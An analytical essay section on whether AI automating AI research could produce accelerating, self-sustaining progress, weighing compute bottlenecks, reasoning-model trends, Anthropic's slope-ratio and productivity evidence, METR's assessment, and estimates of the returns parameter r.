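An AI could still get 10,000 times as much hardware if it started on the equivalent of about 1,600 H100s or fewer. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, so this jump could take place largely inside one company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

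People in the field call this a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware exists before the software that can make full use of it. If a company developed an AI that could do expert research, it could run millions of copies without buying more chips. But Yudkowsky meant his bonanza to enlarge one mind, and he doubted that adding minds would do as much, pointing out that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human.

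### Whether research would run short of experiments

Millions of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and near 0 when it cannot.

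They got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted computing power directly, their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can largely replace computing power. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, since these become more expensive as the models grow, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second estimate is right, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

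The data are not good enough to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The same work may be classified differently in the two figures, but outsiders clearly know little about how the companies use their computers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments sometimes predict what will work in large models and sometimes may not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

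Whitfill and Wu's equations also raise a problem for the uranium-brick argument. Their conditions for explosive growth depend on how well labor replaces computing power and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but not on the amount of computing power. A company that suddenly got ten times as much would make faster progress, but a process that was going to fade would still fade, as when k goes from 0.2 to 0.4. For the bonanza to carry an AI past the critical point, more hardware must also raise the return on each new idea.

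Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. This suggests that some ideas help much more on large machines, as Yudkowsky supposed. But human researchers found most of those ideas, and the estimate doesn't provide a value of k for an AI that has to find its own.

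## Case three: AI progress since 2024

Several measures of AI ability have risen faster since 2024 than before. The speedup could be a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old pace, a lasting change to a faster but steady pace, or the start of a loop like Yudkowsky's sustained recursion, in which each gain raises the rate of later ones. All three look nearly the same on a graph in the first months.

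### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning model", meaning a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up around that time, using four measures. The first is Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. The second is the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. The third measure combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

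The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, added the next observation and repeated the test. All the measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

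By this account the change was both a step and a lasting increase in pace. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data do not rule out a loop. The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of task, because the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. On WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the results best, although only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

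Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks much of the early progress came from using up an easily exploited resource. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computing power for inference, the process of answering each question, raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing power.

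Companies could afford increases of that size because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a company that has spent 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on the earlier stages of training can raise this to 10% and increase its total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two amounts are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by about a million. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling up reinforcement learning.

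That would make reinforcement learning a one-time gain in the sense of an unused stock that companies have now mostly drawn down. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of the argument but calls the evidence thin, because Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on one company's graphs. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computing power.

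Epoch AI also doubts that inference will remain expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and about 5 million with another that December. The later model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

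This is a good reply to the claim that progress must soon become unaffordable, but it doesn't make reasoning models a loop, because people invented the method and have been making it cheaper. The rise would become part of a loop only if the models took over a large share of that work.

### The Mythos Preview slope ratio

Anthropic tried to detect such a loop in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on its tests of that model. It combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks on about 300 models into one index, the AECI, adapted from Epoch AI's index. The method places test difficulty and model ability on the same scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

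Anthropic then took only its own models that had set a new high and fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one up to a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The "slope ratio" is the later slope divided by the earlier one. With the breakpoint set at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

A single jump can produce numbers like these. Suppose an index rises by one point a month, reaching 20 in month 20 and 22 in month 22. In month 24 a new model scores 28, four points above the trend line. Measured from month 20, the index has climbed eight points in four months, a slope ratio of 2. Measured from month 22, it has climbed six points in two months, a ratio of 3. If later models go back to gaining a point a month, the underlying pace never changed. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.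 Few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where automating AI research dramatically speeds up progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it. The researchers responsible for the gains told the company in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are confidential.

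The cause of the bend matters more than its size because the cause affects what will happen next. If people found a better way to train models, the next discovery need not come any sooner, but if earlier models did much of the research, a better model should do even more of it next time. Either cause could produce the same slope ratio. A human discovery can also start a feedback loop if it produces the first model good enough at research to help build better ones.

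Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that the slope reflects help from models that came before Mythos Preview, so even a bend caused by AI would be evidence about those models and not the new one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up more.

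By September, Anthropic had several later models to compare. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that these later models stood about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had. The company concluded that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". This is the step from the illustration. But the evidence was limited, because the latest three models scored 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0, and each score's margin of error spanned about ten points.

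### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic believes that its models speed up its research. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

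Anthropic also regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make it run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The company warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was. It also warns that lines of code overstate productivity and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below 4-fold.

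Claude was weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

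Estimating research productivity from code output requires some assumptions. In a July note, METR (2026) assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. The calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

The survey figures are harder to interpret. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may mean that this week's tasks, including some that nobody would otherwise have done, would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, complained that Anthropic had not explained which it meant. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the second, stronger kind of gain was a factor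 of about 1.55. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for having a small sample and asking for estimates that people find hard to make accurately.

Redwood Research also worked out what a real fourfold gain would do. It assumed that the pace of software research grows with the 0.55th power of labor speed when computing power for experiments stays the same. Working four times as fast then gives about 2.15 times the software progress. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so the total is

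2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

By the same formula, doubling overall progress takes a 5.3-fold labor gain, and the 1.55-fold gain that Redwood Research thought likely multiplies progress by less than 1.2. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take about ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Much of this disagreement could come from the exponent. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and doubling progress takes a gain of about 21-fold at 0.3 but 3.7-fold at 0.7.

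### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

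METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, though causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

These findings conflict with Anthropic's description of a one-time event, but the two overlap more than they first appear to. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well, while a jump with no change of pace fits badly.

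In a new comment on METR's findings from November 2026, posted in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation without a feedback loop. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, some company should now be improving four times as fast as the original trend, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later.

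This reading explains the timing well. METR's case for AI as the main cause rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less confident about why.

Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of that report that the true factor was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)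 finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress keeps accelerating only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize this balance in a number called r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. r is a different quantity from Yudkowsky's k, but the dividing line is 1 for both.

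They explain it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month on fixed hardware. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the first three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Progress is steadily exponential when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

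In a more general form, let S be the level of software, and let research effort grow in proportion to S because more efficient software can run more AI researchers. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by S^(βr), while the growing difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by S^(−β), where β measures how fast they get harder to find. Together,

growth rate ∝ S^(β(r − 1)).

Suppose, for illustration, that β = 1 and that software (S) doubles once a year until AI takes over the research. This gives the rate a one-time increase to ten doublings a year. Ten doublings later, S is 1,024 times as high.

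| r | Doublings a year just after automation | Ten doublings later | Time those ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 1.25 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 10 | 40 | 6.5 months |

All three cases begin with the same tenfold jump, and after one doubling their rates are 8.1, 10 and 11.5 doublings a year, too close to distinguish with benchmarks as noisy as the AECI. The loop with r = 0.7 slows back to one doubling a year after a little over four years. By then it has produced almost seven more doublings than the old pace would have, so even a loop that fades can produce a hundredfold gain over that pace.

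The result also depends on β. In Eth and Davidson's own version, β equals 1/r, which would make the rates after ten doublings about 0.5 and 32 instead of 1.25 and 40.

Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, collects estimates of r in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Epoch AI found values between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI. Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2 after adjusting for other factors, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought considers it about 50% likely that the software loop alone would keep accelerating.

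That range is too wide for a forecast. In the illustration, r = 0.4 would bring the rate down to one doubling every six years, while r = 3.6 would send it past any physical limit. The underlying data have several weaknesses:

- They mostly measure efficiency, such as the 18-fold fall between 2012 and 2017 in the computing power needed to run image-recognition software of a given quality. New abilities are much harder to count.
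- The number of researchers in a field stands in for research effort.
- Those researchers had more and more computing power for experiments over the same years. If ideas depend on experiments, r would be lower on fixed hardware.
- Past values may not last, because r must fall as software approaches its physical limits.

The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, but in September Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 did not seem close to replacing its senior researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, considers what happens before that point. She calculates that doubling overall progress would at first take a four- to ninefold speedup of human researchers. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so she thinks the speedup may now have to be about tenfold to keep the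 doubled pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

On this reasoning, a single improvement in researchers' productivity raises the rate of progress only for a while. If progress stays twice as fast for years, without faster growth in staff or hardware, AI's contribution must be growing too. That growth could come from a loop with r above 1, or from AI taking over a growing share of the researchers' tasks, which can happen only once.
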